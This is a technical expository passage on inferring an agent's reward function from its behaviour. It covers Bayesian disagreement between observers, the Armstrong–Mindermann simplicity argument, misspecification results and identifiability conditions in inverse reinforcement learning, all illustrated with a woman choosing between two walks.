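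If a limited training set had many examples with reward functions close to $R_1$ and few with reward functions close to $R_2$, the method could estimate different likelihoods for $R_1$ and $R_2$, although their true likelihoods are equal. An observer could mistake this difference for evidence that the woman enjoys the walk left. With enough training examples near both, the difference would disappear, and the odds between $R_1$ and $R_2$ would return to the prior odds.

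## What if observers disagree about how values produce behaviour?

So far, Ann and Bob have disagreed about what the woman wants but agreed about how her wants turn into choices. Real observers often disagree about both. If Ann thinks people mostly do what they enjoy, and Bob thinks people mostly do what they feel they ought to, then every walk to the left can make Ann more confident that the woman likes going left and Bob more confident that she doesn't.

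### One record, two readings

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies this kind of disagreement in a very simple setting. Two people watch an endless series of two-valued signals to learn which of two states is the true one. In the usual model, both people know how often each state produces each signal. In this paper, each has only a probability distribution over that frequency. The paper is about economics, but its model also fits the walking woman. The state is which walk she would rather take, the signal is the walk she does take, and the unknown frequency is the behavioural model.

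Let $f_L(p)$ be the density that an observer gives to a long-run frequency $p$ of left turns if the woman prefers left, and $f_R(p)$ the density if she prefers right. Let $\pi_L$ and $\pi_R$ be the observer's prior probabilities for the two preferences. After $n$ mornings with $k$ left turns, the odds on "prefers left" are

$$\frac{\pi_L}{\pi_R} \cdot \frac{\int p^k(1-p)^{n-k} f_L(p)\,dp}{\int p^k(1-p)^{n-k} f_R(p)\,dp}$$

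Now divide both integrals by $\int p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp$. The upper one becomes an average of $f_L$, in which each frequency counts in proportion to how well it fits the record. As the record grows, nearly all the weight moves to the frequency $\rho$ with which she actually goes left. If the density is continuous, the average tends to $f_L(\rho)$. The same happens below, so

$$\text{limiting odds} = \frac{\pi_L}{\pi_R} \cdot \frac{f_L(\rho)}{f_R(\rho)}$$

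Suppose Ann and Bob both start out thinking that the woman is equally likely to prefer either walk, and she then goes left on 80% of mornings. Ann's density at 0.8 is 1.6 if the woman prefers left and 0.4 if she prefers right, a ratio of 4 to 1, so Ann's probability for "prefers left" tends to 0.8. Bob's densities are 0.5 and 1.5, a ratio of 1 to 3, so his probability tends to 0.25, and watching her has made them disagree about what she wants.

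Their forecasts still merge, because both observers' densities are positive everywhere, and both end up giving an 80% chance to a left turn tomorrow.

The limit formula for a known behavioural model still applies if we treat each pair of a preference and a frequency as one hypothesis. But when the observers knew the behavioural model, all the reward functions in a class agreed on whether left was better than right and by how much, whereas now a single class contains opposite preferences.

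The densities are never zero, so neither observer ever becomes certain of what the woman wants. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), an earlier version of the paper, adds that every model of this kind has some pairs of priors from which the disagreement is certain to grow.

An observer who gives no probability to some frequencies may never correct her forecasts. Suppose she is certain that the woman takes her preferred walk on exactly 70% of mornings, but the woman goes left on 95%. The observer becomes certain that the woman prefers left, but keeps forecasting a 70% chance of a left turn forever and attributes the extra left turns to luck. Acemoglu and colleagues find this refusal to question the model unappealing. They give the example of inspectors looking for radioactive residue. Residue at three sites suggests that a country has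 a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere suggests that something is wrong with the measurements. Similarly, a woman who hasn't missed a left turn in ten years might be following doctor's orders.

Only some kinds of doubt cause lasting disagreement. The 2006 version proves that if both observers are certain that each state produces its own signal more than half the time, they will learn the state and agree about it, however unsure they are of the exact frequency. Ann and Bob therefore only need to be sure that the woman usually takes the walk she prefers. Boltzmann choice implies this for every positive $\beta$, so two observers who disagree only about $\beta$ will still come to agree on which walk she likes better. They can disagree forever only if at least one of them thinks she might usually take the walk she likes less.

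### When the doubt about the model is tiny

Acemoglu and colleagues show that even a small doubt about the behavioural model can cause a large disagreement.

Suppose Ann's prior probability that the woman prefers left is 2/3, and Bob's is 1/3. Ann is 99% sure that the woman takes her preferred walk on 79.5% to 80.5% of mornings. Bob is 99% sure that the figure is between 81.5% and 82.5%. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all frequencies from 0 to 1, which gives a density of 99.01 inside the expected range and 0.01 outside it.

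If the woman goes left on 80% of mornings, Ann's density is 99.01 on the hypothesis that the woman prefers left and 0.01 on the hypothesis that she prefers right. Ann's odds on left grow by a factor of 9,901, so she becomes practically certain. Bob expected a woman who prefers left to go left on about 82% of mornings, and one who prefers right to go left on about 18%. Because 80% is outside both ranges, his density is 0.01 on both hypotheses, and he stays at 1/3 forever. If the woman went left on 82% of mornings, Bob would learn her preference and Ann would not.

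Before the first morning, Ann is about 99% sure that she will learn what the woman wants and that Bob won't, and Bob is just as sure of the reverse. Their final opinions will stay at least about a third apart on every record, even if the 1% is reduced further and the two ranges shrink and move closer together, as long as the ranges don't overlap.

The general theorem shows that every model in which the observers know the frequencies has this weakness. In each such model, adding some vanishingly small doubt leaves each observer almost certain of learning the truth, but also almost certain of a substantial and permanent disagreement. Agreement is more fragile than learning because it requires each observer to be confident that the other will learn too.

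In the example, Bob oddly treats 82% left turns as overwhelming evidence and 80% as no evidence at all. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a weaker result for the case where more left turns can never count against "prefers left". A tiny doubt can then still leave each observer with a substantial probability of permanent disagreement, but no longer with near certainty.

Whether more ordinary doubts have this effect depends on how fast an observer's density falls with distance from the expected frequency. Suppose Ann and Bob both start at 50%. Ann expects the woman to take her preferred walk on about 90% of mornings, and Bob expects about 60%. The woman goes left on 90% of mornings. Bob expected about 60% left turns if she prefers left and about 40% if she prefers right, so he is surprised either way and has to compare an error of 0.3 with one of 0.5.

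If his errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the larger error is about 3,000 times less probable. Bob ends up 99.97% sure that she prefers left, and would be surer still with a smaller standard deviation. But if the density far from the centre falls only as the inverse square of the distance, the larger error is 0.3²/0.5² = 0.36 times as probable as the smaller one, and Bob ends up only about 74% sure. Making him more confident in his model doesn't change this, because it makes both errors less probable but leaves the ratio of their probabilities the same.

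So exponential tails, or thinner ones like those of the normal distribution, restore agreement as the doubt vanishes, but polynomial tails do not. (The list summarising this part of the 2016 paper swaps the two cases by mistake.) Polynomial tails can arise naturally. For example, an observer who thinks the errors are normal but doesn't know their variance has a t-distribution, which has polynomial tails. Someone who isn't sure how far to trust a behavioural model is in much the same position.

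The third result is more reassuring. Early on, a record contains only coarse information, which both observers interpret in nearly the same way. If they would have agreed without their doubts, then small enough doubts let their opinions come arbitrarily close, and stay that close for arbitrarily long, before they separate. Acemoglu and colleagues work through an example with priors of 2/3 and 1/3, in which the doubt and the width of the expected range are both about one in a thousand. The expected gap between the two opinions shrinks at first, begins to grow rapidly after about 30 observations, and eventually approaches 5/9. Observers with a limited record may therefore agree and wrongly conclude that more evidence could only bring them closer together.

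The theorem shows only that some vanishing doubts lead to permanent disagreement. If Ann and Bob have the same doubts about the frequencies, their agreement persists as the doubts vanish. In the example with fat tails, the final gap shrinks to zero as their expected frequencies approach each other.

### Any reward function can explain any behaviour

Observers in Acemoglu and colleagues' model are unsure of a frequency, but in Armstrong and Mindermann's (2017) *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they are unsure of the entire behavioural model. The paper represents this model as a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. The planner contains all of an agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly and has to split it into a planner and a reward function such that $p(R) =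 \pi$.

Every reward function is part of some such split, because a planner can simply ignore the reward function and return $\pi$ every time. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function at all. For a woman who walks left every morning, three very simple splits are:

- *Indifferent.* The planner returns her actual policy whatever the reward function, and the reward is 0 for everything. She wants nothing and walks left like clockwork.
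- *Rational.* The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. She loves everything she does.
- *Anti-rational.* The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. She hates everything she does, and does it for that reason.

The last trick works on any split, including a sensible one. Define the opposite of a planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

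$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

So for every account of what the woman wants, there is another that makes the same predictions, in which her wants are reversed and so is the way she acts on them. Putting her in more environments may not help, because the second account can also predict what she does there. This makes the problem worse than the "experimental" ambiguity of an agent who always acts optimally.

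In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy given a reward function is an average over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

Without a prior over planners, $P(p)$, an observer has no likelihood and cannot update. If Ann and Bob have different priors over planners, they have different likelihoods for the same record, just as they did when they had different densities for the frequency of left turns. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without further assumptions.

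They also point out that a helper who wanted to act on the woman's behalf could not play it safe. By a theorem from Everitt and colleagues, whatever the helper does, some reward function consistent with her behaviour makes that choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

### Does simplicity favour the intended explanation?

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that preferring simple hypotheses doesn't help here, although it usually weakens results of this type and the three splits above certainly look contrived. They measure an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps.

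1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit the policy can compute the policy by applying one to the other. This takes very little extra code, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can write down the indifferent, rational and anti-rational pairs with very little extra code. These pairs are therefore hardly more complex than the policy.
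3. So each of the three is almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

In symbols, if $(p_0, R_0)$ is one of the three and $(p, R)$ is any other pair that fits, then $K(p_0, R_0) \le K(p, R) + c$ for some small constant $c$.

The intended explanation, which matches human judgements about what the woman wants and where she goes wrong, is probably much longer. If it is just 20 bits longer than the indifferent pair, a prior that halves with every extra bit favours the indifferent pair by about a million to one, and the record can never change these odds.

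One of this argument's two premises is that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning it can express a few basic operations briefly, such as picking the best action or changing a sign. In a language designed for the purpose, the code for the intended pair could be a single 0. The choice of language changes every complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. Still, it would be strange to hope that a quirk of the language makes the right values the simplest.

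The other premise, that the intended pair is more complex than the policy, is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by arguing that a full account of someone's biases contains a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner has to include such effects and classify them as biases rather than tastes. The policy already contains the behaviour but not the classification, which depends on who is judging. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, people disagree about which choices are rational in the same experiment, and one person's report of his own values can change with the order of the questions. The long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule for separating values from errors is also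 evidence for the conjecture, though not proof.

The argument about the mirror image doesn't depend on this conjecture. Changing two signs takes very little code, so $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$ always have similar complexity in a reasonable language. Their probabilities can still differ a lot, since a difference of ten bits would make one about a thousand times as probable as the other. But a program that looks for the worst action is about as long as one that looks for the best, so simplicity is not guaranteed to favour the correct pair by even that much.

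Could a different measure of simplicity do better? The rational pair looks inefficient, since its planner has to work out the policy again for every action it compares. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also count running time, and find that the indifferent pair is still among the simplest. The other two are as well, if planners can read the code of the reward function and take shortcuts. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because each of the three pairs has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but one could then combine them, for instance by making the woman indifferent in half of all situations and rational in the rest. (Whether some other simplicity prior could settle the matter is a question about shared priors more generally.)

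People work out what others want all the time and often agree about it, which may seem to contradict the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this happens, and conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hold that nobody could have learned them from observing behaviour alone. On this view, when Ann and Bob agree that a woman who walks into a door didn't mean to, it is because they started with similar ideas about people.

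A more important limit is that the theorem concerns behaviour alone, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give an example of what else could help. A poker player has a hand that only one particular pair of cards could beat, but her opponent has been playing with great confidence, and she decides to call. She may want to win money, in which case she estimates her chances from the cards and calls because they are good. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she estimates her chances from his behaviour and calls because they are bad. Her call fits both goals, even though they are opposites here. Someone who could inspect the procedure that led to the call could tell which goal she has.

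This works only if the parts of the procedure mean what they seem to mean. A variable named "probability of winning" is easy to interpret in a program written for the example, but a brain has no such labels. The example still shows that two agents with the same policy can differ in ways that bear on their values, so the theorem doesn't establish that there are no facts about values.

As Skalse and Abate describe it, the theorem also applies only to an observer who learns the reward function and the behavioural model at the same time, from a single stream of data, and who prefers explanations that are simple as a whole. They mention a 2019 study in which Shah and colleagues learned the two in separate steps but ran into significant practical difficulties.

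### When the observers share a wrong model

Ann and Bob would avoid these disagreements by adopting the same behavioural model. But if that model is wrong, their hypotheses may all give the wrong probabilities for what the woman does.

In 1966 Robert Berk described where posteriors go in such cases. Under suitable conditions, they concentrate on the hypotheses whose predictions are closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is relative entropy. If the woman really goes left with probability $q$ each morning and a hypothesis says $p$, it is

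$$D(q \,\|\, p) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This is the rate at which the hypothesis's log odds fall against a hypothesis that gives the true probability. If several hypotheses are equally close to the truth by this measure, the posterior may never converge, as Acemoglu and colleagues note in their summary of Berk's result.

The wrong values can give the most accurate predictions. Suppose Ann and Bob consider only two reward functions. $R_3$ gives a reward of 0.611 for walking right, and the other gives 0.292 for walking left. Both observers assume Boltzmann choice with $\beta = \ln 4$ (about 1.39), so they expect the woman to go left on 30% of mornings under $R_3$ and on 60% under the other function. She really has $R_3$, but she is far more careless than they think, with a $\beta$ of about 0.13. She therefore goes left on 48% of mornings, which is closer to the 60% predicted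 by the wrong function.

The relative entropy is 0.071 for $R_3$ and 0.029 for its rival. The odds therefore shift toward the rival by an average factor of $e^{0.042}$ per morning, or roughly four million over a year. Ann and Bob both become certain that the woman prefers left, although she prefers right and goes right slightly more often. This happens whatever their priors, as long as both gave the rival some probability. Both also gave the true reward function some probability, but that doesn't prevent the error.

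Here the observers could notice their mistake, because they keep forecasting 60% left turns while the woman makes 48%. They could also have avoided it by considering more reward functions. If they had allowed every multiple of $R_3$, a version with rewards slightly less than a tenth as large would have fitted her behaviour exactly. They would then have correctly inferred that she prefers right, but misjudged how much.

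### Which mistakes in the model are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out in general which mistakes about the behavioural model are harmless. They consider an observer who assumes the wrong model but finds a reward function that, under that model, fits the agent's policy perfectly. The mistake is harmless if every reward function that fits in this way is equivalent to the true one. Equivalence can mean that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order or, less strictly, that they have the same optimal policies.

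| Observer's model | Mistakes that preserve the ranking of all policies | Mistakes that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | none | none |
| Boltzmann choice | a wrong $\beta$ | any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Entropy-regularised choice | a wrong weight on entropy | some others, with no simple description |

The entry for Boltzmann choice in the last column is encouraging, and resembles the earlier result about signals that are right more than half the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice can be quite wrong about how the agent makes mistakes and still learn what would be best for the agent, as long as the agent chooses the best action more often than any worse one. This condition fails for a man who smokes every day and wishes he didn't, and for anyone else whose bias regularly leads to the wrong choice.

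Under all three models, even a small mistake about the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, although in 2022 they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still lead to a nearly correct reward function. They measure the error as a distance between reward functions that is 0 if the two rank all policies alike and never exceeds 1. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, no bound below 0.5 on the error holds for every agent, and two reward functions at a distance of 0.5 have almost nothing in common. The result holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next, and a similar one holds for the transition probabilities.

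For example, suppose the walking woman gets a reward of −0.5 for going left and 0 for everything else. Her discount factor is 0.89, but Ann and Bob think it is 0.9. With $\beta = \ln 4$, she goes left on a third of mornings. If her discount factor were 0.9, this behaviour would also fit a reward function that gives 89.5 for the walk left and −100 for the walk back, because 89.5 − 0.9 × 100 = −0.5. But with her real discount factor, the same reward function makes going left better by 89.5 − 0.89 × 100 = 0.5, so someone who used it to choose for her would wrongly send her left. A smaller mistake about the discount factor can have the same effect if the rewards that cancel are larger.

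Mistakes about transitions work the same way. Suppose the reward for walking left is 100 in the sun and −99 in the rain. The average reward is 0.5 if the sun shines on half of all mornings, as the observers think, but −1.49 if it really shines on 49%. Both sorts of mistake are plausible. Skalse and Abate point out that estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely.

They also prove that no behavioural model is safe against small errors in the policy if its policies vary continuously with rewards, as they do under Boltzmann choice. If walking left is worth 0.01 more to the woman than walking right, she goes left on 50.3% of mornings, and if it is worth 0.01 less, she goes left on 49.7%. An error of one percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The reversal is harmless if she hardly cares which way she walks, but the same percentages could come from a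 woman who cares a lot and chooses very carelessly.

These theorems are easy to overinterpret because they describe the worst case. They require the inference to succeed for every possible reward function, including those with enormous rewards that almost cancel. An observer with a Gaussian prior centred on zero would give rewards of 89.5 and −100 hardly any weight unless the prior was very wide. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of reward functions, or making their definition more probabilistic, could soften the results, although a restricted set is useful only if it contains the true reward function. In the longer account of their work, they also cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues that tested many models of human bias from psychology. Wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate, which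 suggests that better models are worth having.

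## What evidence or assumptions would restore convergence?

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem covers every event that the record eventually settles. If the record settles what the agent's reward function is, opinions about it must also merge.

### A conditional theorem

**Theorem.** Suppose that

1. Ann and Bob share a behavioural model;
2. their priors over reward functions are mutually absolutely continuous;
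3. the endless record $\omega$ determines the reward function, meaning that there is a rule $g$ such that, for every $R$ they consider, $g(\omega) = R$ with $P_R$-probability 1.

Then both are certain that the distance between their posteriors over reward functions will go to zero.

To prove it, take any set $B$ of reward functions. By condition 3, "the reward function is in $B$" and "$g(\omega)$ is in $B$" are either both true or both false, with probability 1. Ann must therefore give them the same probability after any record $h_t$, and so must Bob. But the second statement is about behaviour, so

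$$\big|p_A(B \mid h_t) - p_B(B \mid h_t)\big| \le \sup_E \big|P_A(E \mid h_t) - P_B(E \mid h_t)\big|$$

Conditions 1 and 2 make their probabilities for behaviour mutually absolutely continuous, so the right-hand side goes to zero by Blackwell–Dubins. Predictions can never be further apart than the posteriors that produce them, so the two distances are equal, which means Ann and Bob come to agree about her values exactly as fast as they come to agree about her future behaviour.

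Taken literally, condition 3 fails whenever the observers consider every possible reward function, because adding a constant to the reward for every step never changes behaviour. At best, the observers can identify the reward function up to a constant, and the theorem then applies to what remains after the constant is removed.

The ambiguity is much larger in a single environment, with one free number for every state. Observers need either more kinds of evidence or fewer candidates to satisfy condition 3.

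### Ten mornings with a bus

Ann and Bob have watched the woman long enough to exclude $R_3$. Ann gives $R_1$ (she enjoys the walk left) a probability of 75%, Bob gives it 20%, and both give the rest to $R_2$ (she dislikes the walk left but enjoys coming back). Their probabilities for $R_1$ would stay 55 percentage points apart however many more mornings of the same kind they watched.

Now suppose that for ten mornings a bus picks her up at whichever stop she walks to and takes her to work. The ride is worth the same to her from either stop. She no longer walks back, so only the walk out affects her choice. Under $R_1$, left is still worth 1 more than right, and she goes left with probability 0.8. Under $R_2$, left is worth 0.8 less than right, and she goes left with probability $1/(1 + 4^{0.8})$, or 0.248.

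If she goes left on eight of the ten mornings, the odds on $R_1$ over $R_2$ grow by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.248}\right)^{8} \left(\frac{0.2}{0.752}\right)^{2} \approx 828$$

Ann's probability for $R_1$ rises to 99.96% and Bob's to 99.5%, so the distance between them falls from 0.55 to about 0.004. If she had gone left only twice, the odds would have moved by a factor of about 3,800 toward $R_2$, and they would have agreed on $R_2$.

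This works because Ann and Bob agree on which rewards carry over to the new situation. Suppose the woman dreads the gym on the left and enjoys the relief of leaving it. She would feel the same relief on the bus. The ride from the left would then be worth 2 more to her than the ride from the right, so she would keep going left 80% of the time, and both observers would mistakenly become confident in $R_1$.

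### Several environments or discount factors

In the bus example, the evidence only had to separate two known candidates. When every reward function is a candidate, observers need a general test of whether two sets of evidence are enough.

Cao and colleagues obtain one from their formula for the reward functions that fit an entropy-regularised agent, in which the value function $v$ is arbitrary. If two agents have the same reward function, each of their policies gives a formula for it, and the two formulas must agree:

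$$v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T_1(s' \mid s,a)\,v_1(s') - v_2(s) + \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T_2(s' \mid s,a)\,v_2(s') = \lambda \log \frac{\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\pi_1(a \mid s)}$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this gives $nk$ equations for $2n$ unknown values. If the equations fix at least one of the two value functions up to a constant, they also fix the reward function up to a constant. Either different discount factors or sufficiently different transition probabilities can be enough for this.

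Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into one that a computer can check. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in agent $i$'s environment. The two policies identify the reward function up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

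The rank counts how many of the equations are independent. It can't reach $2n$, because the constant always remains free.

Environments often satisfy the rank condition without being specially chosen. Rolland and colleagues generated random transition probabilities for 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. The condition also held for two agents on a grid of 100 squares who differed only in how often their moves went astray, and for two who differed only in their discount factors.

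The walking woman's town is a harder case. Suppose she has a twin with the same reward function, who lives in the same town but has a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9. Let $x$ be how much more the walk left is worth than the walk right, and let $y$ be the same difference for the two walks back. The woman's choices reveal $x + 0.9y$ and her twin's reveal $x + 0.8y$. Together these determine $x$ and $y$, which is enough to tell $R_1$ ($x = 1$, $y = 0$) from $R_2$ ($x = -0.8$, $y = 2$).

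But the rank condition fails, because the twins always have to go out. Adding 5 to the reward for both walks out would change no choice by either of them, so the observers can't learn how walking out compares with walking home. When only the discount factors differ, the condition reduces to

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} T_{a_1} - T_{a_2}\\ \vdots\\ T_{a_1} - T_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = n-1$$

The rank here is 1, but with three states it must be 2 for the twins' choices to identify every reward up to a constant. It would be 2 if the twins could also choose to stay at home, because each could then compare an outing with two steps spent indoors.

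A deadline can replace the twin. Cao and colleagues study agents who know that the process will end after a fixed number of steps. Such an agent behaves differently as the end approaches, so each number of remaining steps acts as a new environment. If the reward function stays the same over time and the observers know what the agent gets at the end, its choices can identify the rewards up to a constant. In an environment without chance, it is enough that the agent can stay where it starts and that the process lasts at least one step longer than the shortest route to the farthest state. If the woman can stay at home, two steps are enough. Because each episode ends, the observers have to watch many of these short episodes.

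These results assume the policies are known perfectly, and the amount of data needed can vary enormously. The twin goes left on 80% of mornings under $R_1$ and on 75.2% under $R_2$. Ann and Bob would typically have to watch her for about a thousand mornings to shift the odds by a factor of 828, as ten mornings with the bus did. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations can have a unique solution and still be so nearly redundant that small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the rewards.

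Errors in the environment model matter for the same reason. If $R_2$ is true and the twin's discount factor is really 0.79, observers who think it is 0.8 will infer a reward of −0.98 for the walk left and 2.2 for the walk back, instead of −0.8 and 2. These errors are tolerable only because the twins' discount factors are fairly far apart. Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin. If the matrices are off by at most $\epsilon$, the condition is guaranteed to hold when the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma_1, \gamma_2)$.

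Some ambiguities remain however many agents we observe. Suppose the woman's state includes the weather, which she can't affect. One can add any amount to her reward on sunny days without changing her choices, because none of them affects how many sunny days there will be. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward function is never identifiable when the state includes a variable of this kind, even if the variable behaves differently in each agent's environment. Such variables are common in economics, where a firm can't control demand or its own luck. In a standard investment model with 400 states, observing two firms gave a rank of 552, but identification required 799.

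Observers can sometimes predict what an agent will do in a new environment without identifying its reward function. Rolland and colleagues also tested a grid on which a random wind pushes the agent about. Observing four agents, each under a different wind, narrowed down the reward function as far as observing agents in such environments could. This didn't identify the reward function, but any reward function that fitted all four agents also produced optimal behaviour under other winds. Their general condition is that observing an agent in the new environment wouldn't narrow down the reward function any further.

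The biggest drawback of this approach is that it assumes the agents share one reward function, which is hard to justify for two people, even twins, though easy to assume for two robots. Rolland and colleagues suggest following a single agent as its environment changes, which instead requires assuming that the agent's values stay the same throughout. Either way, Ann and Bob have to agree on the assumption beforehand, because if they allow each agent its own reward function, every additional agent adds a new set of free parameters.

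### Experiments that the observers design

Observers who can choose the environments need surprisingly few of them. Amin and Singh give a two-stage procedure for an agent who never makes mistakes and whose reward depends only on the state.

The first stage finds the states with the highest and lowest rewards. In each experiment, the observer links the states in pairs and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which it prefers. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar series of rounds finds the worst.

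The second stage measures the rewards of the states between the worst and the best. In each of these states, the agent can either stay or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1 - \alpha$. If it stays, its present state is worth at least as much as the gamble, and the observer makes the gamble more attractive next time. If it gambles, the observer makes the gamble less attractive. Each experiment halves the uncertainty about every state at once. On a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1, the procedure finds the rewards of $d$ states to within $\epsilon$ in $O(\log(d/\epsilon))$ experiments. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, fewer than thirty experiments are enough.

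Because the agent never makes mistakes, the observers still learn its rewards only up to a constant and a positive factor. They also have to see what it would do in every state.

Because few experimenters can rearrange the world so freely, Amin and Singh also consider one who must choose from a fixed list of environments. The experimenter repeatedly picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of reward functions, then observes the agent in it. This greedy rule comes within $\epsilon$ of the best guarantee any strategy could give with $n$ experiments, and needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments to do so. It works because experiments have diminishing returns, so an environment that would eliminate little now can't eliminate more later.

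The test used mazes with 100 squares, where the experimenter could only move the walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. With a single maze, a standard IRL method got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5, even with the best combination of maze and settings.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Amin, Jiang and Singh, studies an observer who watches one person perform many tasks. The person brings the same intrinsic reward function to every task, and each task adds its own reward, which the observer knows. Someone parking a car, for example, wants to complete the manoeuvre but also doesn't want to box in the neighbours. If the observer can choose the tasks, the number of demonstrations needed is only $O(\log(1/\epsilon))$, however many states there are.

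In every state, the person can stay or leave for a reference state whose reward the observer has set to 0. The observer adds a known bonus or penalty for staying and varies it until the person's choice changes. If the person stays with a penalty of 0.3 and leaves with a penalty of 0.4, the state has an intrinsic reward between 0.3 and 0.4. The known task rewards also provide a unit for measuring intrinsic rewards, so the scale is no longer arbitrary. But the observer must be right about how much the bonus or penalty matters to the person, and two observers who disagree about this will infer different intrinsic rewards from the same choices.

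If someone else sets the tasks, the observer may never learn the reward function. Amin and colleagues consider a learner that proposes a policy for each task. The person steps in with a demonstration only if the proposal is worse than the best policy by more than $\epsilon$. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains every intrinsic reward function still possible, and proposes what would be best if the one at the centre were true. Each mistake rules out about half of the ellipsoid, and the learner replaces what remains with the smallest ellipsoid around it. With $d$ unknown rewards between −1 and 1, it makes at most

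$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

mistakes, whatever the tasks and however many there are. For ten rewards and $\epsilon = 0.1$ this is about 1,065. Some sequences of tasks force any learner to make at least on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ mistakes, so the number must grow with $d$.

A learner can stop making mistakes without knowing what the person values. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can just copy a single demonstration. Amin and colleagues prove that the learner has identified the reward function to within $\epsilon$ if *no possible task* could lead it into another mistake. Likewise, if Ann and Bob agreed about what the woman would do in every possible environment, not only in her own town, they would have very little left to disagree about.

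### Agreement by convention

One can also satisfy condition 3 by removing candidates. A common way is to fix the reward of one action in every state. Kang calls this the anchor-action assumption and associates it with Magnac and Thesmar.

If $r_0$ is the list of fixed rewards for the anchor action, $T_0$ its transition matrix, and $\pi_0$ the list of probabilities with which the agent takes it, Cao and colleagues' formula becomes an equation for the value function:

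$$v = (I - \gamma T_0)^{-1}(r_0 - \lambda \log \pi_0)$$

This always has exactly one solution, which determines all the other rewards. The $n$ fixed rewards replace the $n$ free numbers, and one agent in one environment is enough.

Ann and Bob can therefore reach complete agreement about the woman tomorrow, if they adopt the same convention. But different conventions lead them to agree on different things:

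| Convention | Walk left | Walk right | Back from left | Back from right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The walk right and both walks back are worth 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The walk left and both walks back are worth 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both walks out and the walk back from the right are worth 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 0 |

All three rows predict that she goes left 80% of the time. The woman in the first row enjoys the walk left, the one in the second dislikes the walk right, and the one in the third looks forward to coming home. As a prior, a convention gives probability zero to all but one reward function in each class, and nothing in the record can show that the remaining one is wrong.

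Amin and colleagues fix the reward of one reference state at 0, which is harmless because it only removes a constant that no behaviour could reveal in any environment. Fixing the reward of one action in every state is a stronger assumption, because it selects among reward functions that would lead to different choices after a landslide or with a bus. It is justified when the observers know that action's reward. An economist might reasonably assume that a firm earns nothing after it closes down, but nobody has a comparable reason to think that walking home is worth nothing to the woman.

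Other restrictions can turn out to be inconsistent with the record. Suppose the observers assume that the reward depends only on the state, not the action. Cao and colleagues show that the policy then has to satisfy $nk$ equations with only $n$ unknowns, so for many policies no reward function of this kind fits. If one does fit, a single environment can identify it up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues point out that the exact condition for this is the same as for two agents who differ only in their discount factors. The woman's town again does not meet this condition unless she can stay at home.

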